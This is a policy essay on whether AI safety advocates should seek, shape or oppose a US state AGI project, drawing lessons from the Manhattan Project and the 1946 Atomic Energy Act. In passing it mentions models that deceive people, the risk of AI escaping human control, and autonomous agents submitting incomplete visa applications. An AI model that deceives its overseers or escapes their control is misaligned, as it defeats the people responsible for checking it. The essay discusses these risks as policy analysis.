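# Whether AI safety advocates should call for, shape or oppose state control of frontier AI

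## State control of frontier AI and the three stances towards it

State control of frontier AI means government direction of the people, machines and decisions that produce the most capable artificial intelligence models. In the United States, private companies build these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work, may follow. Whoever controls either would hold unusual military and economic power, so people inside and outside Washington have begun to ask whether companies should make the decisions alone.

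AI safety advocates, the people and groups whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, disagree about state control of frontier AI. Some want the government to take over the development of AGI. Some expect a government takeover whatever they say, and work on making it less dangerous. Others try to prevent one because they think a government monopoly on superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe. Most of them fear much the same outcomes but disagree about whether government control would make those outcomes more or less likely.

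### What a government could take over

A frontier model depends on skilled staff, computing hardware, the model weights, and decisions about training and release. A government could take control of one of these and leave the others alone.

The staff are researchers and engineers on company payrolls. They have know-how that nobody has written down, they can resign, and some are foreign citizens, which would complicate any project under secrecy rules. The hardware is more scattered. Google owns data centres and designs its own chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger firms, so a government that seized Anthropic would not get the machines Anthropic runs on. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest part to move or steal, since whoever copies them has the model. Once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download,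 a government can no longer consolidate them, because it cannot recall the copies.

For now, company executives and boards make the decisions on training and release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic chose the delay itself and could presumably have shortened it too.

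### From regulation to a state AGI project

Regulation is the mildest form of state control. It sets general rules for every developer but leaves each to run its own business within them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law, with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's plan would also let the government block models it deems unsafe. These controls are substantial, but a company under such a law would still decide what to build and keep its staff and model weights.

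Soft nationalization is a gradual rise in state control over AI companies through many separate policy measures, without a transfer of ownership. These measures can target one company at a time and arrive with little warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The Commerce Department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after talks in which Anthropic promised to work with officials on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the directive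 the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time. They also report that OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 Sol model first to partners approved by the administration. Within one month, officials had decided who could use new models from two companies without taking ownership of either company.

Government consolidation, a stronger form of state control, brings a country's leading AI efforts together under state direction, with or without state ownership. No American example exists, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose the president used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, to order three developers to train one joint model at a guarded site under a federal director. Shareholders would still own all three firms, but the firms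 would no longer compete in any way that mattered for safety. It is doubtful that the Act permits such an order.

The strongest form of state control is a state AGI project, in which a government directs a single programme to build AGI. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb. The Army directed that work, but private firms such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract, so the project did not depend on nationalizing companies. A state AGI project does not strictly require consolidation either. A government could hire a new team and leave the private developers running beside it, though this would add a competitor to the race.

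The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, applies AI to research in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Officials liken it to the Manhattan Project, but it spreads scientific work across many institutions and leaves control of the frontier developers unchanged. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion.

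### Ownership and control

Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state, and arguments about it often conflate the two. Ownership brings a share of the profits and usually a vote. Control, in this dispute, is the power to decide which models a developer trains, how it secures them and who may use them. The June directive gave the government control without ownership.

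A government can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him describing the idea as a partnership with the public. OpenAI's version is a public wealth fund to which it would donate shares, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026), while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) puts the stake under discussion at 5 percent and argues that any such holding should be passive, in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) distinguishes non-voting public shares, which pass on profits, from "golden shares", which would let a government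 veto a company's acts when public safety is at stake. Because of that veto, one golden share could matter more to safety than a large block of non-voting shares.

Kalash sees a danger in even the passive stake, because a state that profits from an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it or enforce liability rules against it. This is a serious objection for safety advocates, since more public ownership could weaken public control. He also writes that nationalization has already begun, but he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as nationalization. That definition would include so much ordinary industrial policy that it becomes hard to tell what anyone supports or opposes.

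The price of a frontier AI company is a reason to think the government is unlikely to buy one. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before July 2026, roughly 190 times the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. People sometimes cite sums of this size as a reason to think a takeover unlikely, but the government could also take control through a Commerce Department directive, which would cost the Treasury next to nothing.

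### Calling, shaping and opposing

An advocate who calls for a state project argues, publicly or privately, that the government should start one. She might draft a memo for a Senate office on why competing companies will not slow down on their own, work out a budget and chain of command for the project, or ask a former colleague at a frontier developer whether he would move to a federal site.

Advocates who take the shaping stance prepare for a state project without campaigning for it, and may privately hope it never happens. They work on details that officials would otherwise settle in a hurry, such as who may order a training run, who sees the results of safety tests, and who can halt all work. They might run an exercise in which agency staff act out the first week of a state takeover, or apply for a security clearance so they can help at short notice.

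An advocate who opposes a state project tries to prevent it, for example by writing testimony against emergency powers over AI companies, looking for sponsors for a bill that would give independent auditors more access, or meeting with a civil-liberties group that has never worked on AI.

People with other aims also hold these positions. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman objects to oligarchs owning a technology on which jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, places the present demands in a long line of calls for political control over new technologies. A safety advocate can use either writer's arguments without sharing their aims. For example, someone who opposes a single state project because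 it would concentrate power may still favour rules on private developers that Thierer would reject.

Many people also take different stances towards different forms of state control. Amodei asks for a law with real force behind it, yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Enforcing such a delay would probably require strong state powers, yet the plan works against consolidation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, which would presumably stop a government from building it too. None of these people could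 give a useful answer about whether they support state control without knowing which decisions the state would make, who would supervise it, and whether it would also build the AI itself.

### The four questions behind each stance

Each stance depends on four questions. How likely is consolidation anyway? Would it be safer than private development? Can advocates change its design? What does their advocacy cost them? A little notation shows how the answers combine. Let *p* be the probability of a state project, *S* the safety of the world with one and *M* its safety with private development, both on whatever scale the advocate prefers. Let *c* be the cost of the work, which differs from one activity to another. Then, roughly:

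- calling for a project is worth Δ*p* × (*S* − *M*) − *c*, where Δ*p* is the rise in probability that the campaign brings about;
- shaping a project is worth *p* × Δ*S* − *c*, where Δ*S* is the improvement in its design;
- opposing a project is worth Δ*p* × (*M* − *S*) − *c*, where Δ*p* is now the fall in probability.

An advocate who thinks a state project is nearly certain has little to gain from calling for it, because its probability *p* cannot rise much further, but a lot to gain from shaping it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast such a project in 2024, and an advocate who believes him should think about its design. If the probability is 10 percent, the same improvement in design is worth a tenth as much as it would be if the project were certain, and other work may be a better use of the advocate's time.

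Whether calling for or opposing state control does good or harm depends on how *S* compares with *M*. It is easy to get this comparison wrong by setting an ideal version of one side against the reality of the other. The relevant private industry is the existing one, whose leaders keep asking for limits on themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. The relevant government is the one that would be in office when the state took control. The comparison also involves more than one safety risk. A single project might lower the risk that an AI system escapes human control but raise the risk of power concentration, in which very few people command the most capable AI and few others can check them.

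Whether advocates can improve the design depends partly on their access to the officials responsible for it. Anthropic's executives negotiated over the June directive with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other officials, and *Ghaffary and Eastland* mention no outside safety group taking part. This is weak evidence because it comes from one hurried episode about access to two models. A state project would take longer to set up and might need people who know how to test its models.

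Advocates spend money and time, and also risk their reputation. Even Amodei's proposal, which is near the mild end of the scale, led David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, to accuse him of seeking rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. An advocate who asks for a state project should expect harsher criticism, and may lose allies she needs to pass more modest laws.

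The notation treats *p* and *S* as if an advocate could change one without changing the other, but a good plan for a state project might make officials more willing to start one. The value of shaping would then include an extra term, Δ*p* × (*S* − *M*), which is negative if a state project would be worse than private development.

### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had no publicly known state AGI project, and its steps towards control all lay in the lower half of the scale. The Pentagon had moved in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and the June directive was no longer in force. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order and a voluntary accord with leading companies, and the vice president spoke in favour of working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’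 executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A coordinating task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October, and its members answer to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, with no part in developing AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The heads of several developers had appealed for limits in September, but no new law had resulted by the time they renewed their appeals on 30 November. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the accord. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for internal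 controls in place (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

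## How the atomic scientists called for a state project and then fought over its control

In the usual account, the Manhattan Project began because worried scientists wrote to the president. An AI safety advocate who asks the government to start an AGI project would be repeating that step, so it matters whether the letter actually led to the project and what happened to the scientists afterwards. They lost nearly all say over the bomb while the Army was building it, and regained a little only after the war, in a fight over the law that would govern atomic energy.

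### The letter of August 1939

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. He and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) said that a single bomb carried into a harbour by boat might destroy the whole port. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

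Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose a trusted person, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments at universities. Any extra money would come from private donors. The Library of Congress (2020), which follows the usual account of the letter's importance, reads this as an indirect request for funding. Even then, he was asking for far less than a state bomb project.

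Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist with access to Roosevelt, delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Szilard and Sachs pressed for more when the committee met again in April, but its members would proceed only in small steps.

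In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the committee into a new research agency under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who could see the president in person. This gave uranium research a strong patron. But Bush, in deference to the Army and Navy, kept foreign-born scientists off the reorganised committee, though they had been its scientific core. The refugees who had asked for government attention thus lost their formal role within about eight months of the committee's first meeting. Around the same time, they and their colleagues arranged to keep reports on uranium out of the journals to avoid helping Germany, beginning the secrecy that would later restrict them.

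### What turned research into a bomb project

The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter did much to change when the United States got the bomb. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. The push to build one came from Britain, where a similar body, the MAUD Committee, found that it would be much easier than the Americans believed. The committee sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure the Americans understood this.

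Bush acted quickly on the British finding. He met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt let him find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but kept the decision on production. On 6 November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later. On 18 December the project gave Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, $400,000 for his work alone, nearly seventy times the first grant to Columbia. The Army took over large-scale work in June 1942 and was responsible for the whole programme by December.

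Wellerstein admits that nobody can test what would have happened without the letter, but the order of events supports his view. Scientists' advocacy may still have mattered. A memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain who feared a German bomb as much as Szilard did, led to the MAUD Committee. Their calculation that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235 eventually reached an administrator with access to the president, just before the United States entered the war. In the notation of the previous section, the letter probably had a small Δ*p* and the calculation a large one. An advocate calling for a state AGI project should therefore expect more from giving new technical evidence to a well-placed official than from an open letter with distinguished signatures.

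The fear of a German bomb, which drove both efforts, turned out to be mistaken. In the summer of 1942 Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. At about that time the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too long to be worth a major effort. British intelligence had reached much the same view of the German programme by the end of 1943, and in November 1944 an American mission following the troops into Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on evidence short of proof, and the work went on with Japan as the target. By then the project had its own staff, factories and budget, and could continue without the German threat that had led Einstein to sign his letter to Roosevelt. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'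 *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein's later remark that he would never have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail.

### The scientists lose the argument over use

In the spring of 1945 the government set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Four physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, served as its Scientific Panel, which linked the laboratories to the policy makers. Compton told the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about the committee's findings on 2 June, and a flurry of activity followed, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The staff had time for this because the laboratory had finished its main task. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that finishing also gave them more distance from the work than their colleagues at Los Alamos had.

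Within days, seven of the scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began from the claim that no American monopoly on the bomb could last. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, Russia almost certainly had uranium, and a larger arsenal would not protect American cities against a surprise attack. Only an international agreement could protect them, and it would require trust that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy. The scientists proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in the desert or on a barren island.

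For readers who thought international control was hopeless, the Franck Report also argued that the United States should delay any demonstration of the bomb and use the time to extend its lead, because other countries would start racing in earnest once they knew that the bomb worked. It suggested that they might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

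The Scientific Panel disagreed with the Chicago group. In its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (1945), the panel said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its four members also said they had no special competence in political and military problems. According to the Department of Energy, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June and confirmed that the bomb should be dropped without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Military censors later inked out parts of the report. But the government had asked four of the most eminent scientists for advice, and they had recommended use, so it would be too simple to say that the Army silenced the scientists at this stage.

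The Army did obstruct Szilard's next attempt. In *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), he asked President Harry Truman on 3 July to rule out atomic attacks in that phase of the war. At the Chicago laboratory, 59 people signed it, and he then softened the text to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 others asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. They also asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers ranged from Wigner and the assistant director Walter Bartky to junior chemists and research assistants.

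Truman never saw Szilard's petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Groves was meanwhile looking for material against Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, to ask about an earlier meeting. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, describes two undated lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. He concludes that officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

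Szilard had reached Roosevelt in 1939 through a friend of a friend. Six years later he knew far more about the bomb and his arguments were no weaker, but he could reach the president only through the project. He had to send his petition through the officers whose plans it challenged, and secrecy rules stopped him from appealing to the public or to Congress.

### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

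Before the war ended, Army general Kenneth Royall and War Department legal adviser William Marbury had begun drafting a peacetime law with the Interim Committee. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes their aim as maximum security and long-lasting military control. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to adopt the resulting May–Johnson bill. It would have given a commission of military and civilian experts power over all forms of atomic energy. Breaking its secrecy rules would have carried penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the American Physical Society.

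Groves, Bush and the chemist James Conant told the House that only sweeping government control could prevent misuse. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though according to the Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer had misgivings. He testified that some secrecy was necessary but that total control should not be the pattern for the future. Time called his support half-hearted. Oppenheimer had spent the war working with the officials who wanted the bill, and he seems to have thought that passing an imperfect law soon was better than going months without one.

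Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, would not accept that trade. They objected to military control of research in peacetime and, according to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, wanted to exchange scientific information freely again. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, and that a few talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

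That autumn the groups at the separate sites formed a federation, soon called the Federation of American Scientists, and opened an office in Washington. Its members wrote to Congress, testified and talked to the press, which almost none of them had done before. The House Military Affairs Committee began to rewrite the bill in response to heavy protest. According to EBSCO's article on the Act, opponents in Congress then got the matter transferred to a new Senate committee, whose chairman, Brien McMahon of Connecticut, sympathised with many of their objections. Truman withdrew his support for the original bill. McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December, less than three months after Truman had asked Congress to pass the first one quickly.

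### What civilian control contained and conceded

McMahon, with help from the scientists, at first left the armed forces out of the new commission. Groves objected to the small military role and to what he saw as weak security. He also opposed requiring commissioners to serve full-time, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. He persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose an amendment, which, according to the Nuclear Museum, led to the Act's Military Liaison Committee. The committee let the armed forces follow the commission's military work and take their objections to higher officials.

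The concessions on secrecy came after the press reported in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been after atomic secrets, and senators tightened the bill's rules on information. The historian Gregg Herken, in the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, thinks that Groves may have leaked the story to a columnist. The scientists' campaign had begun with objections to the security system, but Herken also found that Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week and briefed them on an allied group that the FBI suspected of Communist ties. Higinbotham apparently hoped to head off suspicion of his own organisation.

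The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946, the House passed it in July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The Atomic Energy Commission had five full-time civilian members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It took over the Army's laboratories and plants at the start of 1947.

In other ways the Act was stricter than the scientists had wanted. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material, which fuels bombs and reactors, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It treated a wide range of atomic information as secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a scientist outside the government. The FBI had to investigate people who wanted access. A jury could recommend death for anyone who disclosed such information in order to injure the United States, whereas the May–Johnson bill had alarmed physicists with a penalty of ten years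 in prison. The Act also cut off the exchange of atomic technology with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had given the American bomb project its decisive push in 1941.

### International control

The scientists' largest aim was international control, which no American statute could provide. In March 1946 a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, working for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. No country would then have a national programme, so inspectors would not have to judge whether one was peaceful. Oppenheimer wrote much of the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United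 States to destroy its bombs first, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled. A Dartmouth Alumni Magazine review of the commission's official history attributes the failure to mistrust and rivalry between the two countries. Franck and colleagues had named lack of trust as the one real obstacle to an agreement, but had no remedy for it. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb effort before either the Lilienthal or the Baruch plan existed, so better drafting probably would not have saved them.

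### What the campaign changed

The scientists' clearest achievement in Congress was delay. Truman and the War Department wanted a quick vote, and without the protests they would probably have got one on something close to the original draft of the May–Johnson bill. The delay gave McMahon time to write an alternative. An old American distrust of standing armies also helped the scientists, as did the fact that neither party in Congress had a settled position on atomic energy. Their victory looks smaller when the two bills are compared. Both created a government commission with enormous powers, and the May–Johnson bill would have allowed civilians to run it. The campaign won a guarantee that the commissioners would be civilians, which was worth having but did not determine how they would use those powers.

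The build-up of weapons went ahead under civilian management. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the commission's first years, reports that Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, wrote angrily to Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, in the spring of 1948. He complained that the commission avoided anything that conservative congressmen or the armed forces might dislike. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the programme anyway, and Oppenheimer later lost his security clearance. *Atomic Shield* also records that after the Korean War began in 1950, the commission took on new production goals and chose sites for large new plants. The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

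Even physical custody of nuclear weapons passed to the military. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces held nearly every weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward, although they still needed presidential authority to use one. The Act is hard to blame for the build-up, since military control might have produced the same arsenal or a larger one. But the case still matters to advocates who hope to make a state AGI project safer by choosing who runs it, because the civilians in charge faced the same Soviet Union and answered to the same president as the generals would have.

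### Where the analogy with AI breaks

In 1939 no company made or sold anything that depended on a nuclear chain reaction. The government could enter the field with a $6,000 grant and later pay for new factories of its own. The 1946 law therefore made a state monopoly permanent without taking a working business from anyone. Frontier AI developers already have products, customers, investors and lobbyists. A government that wanted comparable control over AI would have to take it from these companies or compete with them, and it would meet organised industry opposition that the May–Johnson bill did not.

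Commercial use makes the problem harder. Congress kept nuclear power in government hands for eight years before the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up licences and construction permits for private reactors. Few people felt the loss, because nobody yet relied on nuclear electricity. Businesses already use the most capable AI models every day, and Anthropic's customers lost access to two of them because of the export-control directive of June 2026. Officials running a state AGI project would have to cut off such customers, keep serving them, or split civilian models from secret ones, a choice the commission of 1947 did not face.

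The atomic scientists also had time between calling for a project and losing control of it, which AI safety advocates may not have. More than two years passed between the letter and the decision to build a bomb, because nobody yet knew whether a bomb would work. A government that took over a frontier developer now would get a working technology and a trained staff on the first day, so it would not need a long research stage in which outside scientists sat on committees and argued about feasibility. The physicists lobbied most successfully after the war, when the bomb already existed and they could speak in public. If a state project built superintelligence, there might be no comparable period afterwards for Congress to hold hearings and rewrite a bill.

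Bush's committee excluded the foreign-born physicists who had first raised the alarm, and the June directive treated Anthropic's foreign employees in much the same way. A state AI project under strict secrecy rules could likewise begin by excluding some of the advocates who asked for it.

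## The safety case for calling for a state AGI project

Safety advocates who call for a state AGI project worry about China, much as Szilard and Einstein worried about a German bomb when they sought the government's attention. They also distrust the American companies. They say that private developers cut corners on safety because each fears that a rival will overtake it, and that no company can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service. They want a public chain of command, rather than a chief executive, to decide what happens with superintelligence. They also expect that a merged project would have a larger lead over its nearest competitor than any company has now, and could spend the extra time on safety.

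The argument about the lead depends on the argument about security, because a lead gives a project no extra time if China already has its weights. The argument about the chain of command does not depend on either. Someone could accept it while thinking the companies are careful and well guarded.

### What Aschenbrenner predicted and what he recommended

The best-known version of the case is *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, the essay series Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the response to AI would follow the same course as the response to Covid. In late February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. With AI, models would improve every year until scientists, executives and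 officials agreed that AGI was close. Then something would frighten them, perhaps an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed.

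Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily. He did not think literal nationalization was necessary, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would have to pay for the project. He wanted the Senate to confirm the key officials, since Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project. The government would keep the military applications of superintelligence, and companies could sell civilian ones once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing went from bombers to passenger jets. He also hoped for a close alliance of democracies, and an offer to share the benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects.

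Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nevertheless reads the essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That reading goes too far, given the Boeing comparison, but Aschenbrenner does make recommendations. He calls the project the only sane option, and he argues that if it is coming anyway, starting early is better than starting late, because officials would need a couple of years to tighten security and get a merged organisation working. A reader would have to accept his claims about the companies, as well as his forecast, to call for a project.

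### The forecast against events to December 2026

His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. The steps he expected along the way are easier to check.

His predictions about the technology have held up fairly well. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not. The alarming incidents he predicted have also occurred. Autonomous AI systems were involved in several in the summer of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

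The political response has been much milder than he predicted. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, described the government's role as that of a "cop on the beat". The force does include national security officials. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the defence secretary as a member and a Pentagon undersecretary as one of three vice chairs. But the force has 120 days to write recommendations, including on whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, and a government about to run AI development itself would have little need for such advice. The Associated Press reported that the force will also consult consumers and religious organisations, which a government starting a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do. David Sacks, whom the force lists as an outside participant, had warned against nationalization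 in June, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

The companies have not moved towards a merger either. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and around the same time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released new models, Zvi noted. A government that wanted to combine the companies would now also have to deal with Anthropic's public shareholders.

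Some executives take the idea of a state project seriously. Futurism reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that he did not know and that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* also quotes him on the importance of a close partnership between governments and the companies. Altman was speaking just after the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, when every developer had reason to sound cooperative. His remark is weak evidence that a state project would be safer, since he did not expect one to happen and OpenAI went on building models.

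### Rivalry between the companies

Aschenbrenner objects that the developers are start-ups with ordinary commercial incentives. A developer that wanted to slow down before a dangerous step would only lose its place unless its rivals slowed down too. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They found similar worries inside the companies, where many insiders doubted that leaders under heavy pressure to release a model would act on signs that it was deceiving people.

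An earlier proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), was meant to end this race without taking over the companies' ordinary business. The project would have five functions:

- bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks;
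- compel the companies to work together on safety research, and to train and test dangerous models in those data centres;
- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models;
- give the government computing power to train models for its own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

The restrictions on a company would depend on which of three risk tiers its work fell into. Work that used or extended existing models could continue as before. A company building a model a little more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

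The proposal is awkward for anyone who wants to slow the race, because the government would train models far more powerful than companies could afford at the time, in order to learn about their dangers years early. The author admits that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but would rather find out under controlled conditions. He thought several billion dollars would be enough. Two years later, Harris and Harris expected a full superintelligence project to cost well over $300 billion a year, roughly what the big cloud companies were about to spend on infrastructure, and doubted that the government could pay for all of it.

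If the problem is that no company will risk slowing down alone, a law that slows all of them would also solve it, without merging them. Amodei's five-part plan for legislation, which Zvi describes in *AI #197*, is an attempt at such a law. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation may work if AI develops slowly but would fail during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI research. He imagines leaders who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests are ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen their weights. No agency could make that decision by publishing draft rules and waiting for comments. The Foundation for American Innovation proposal adds that established companies tend to capture licensing systems, and that such systems do nothing about people who misuse openly published models.

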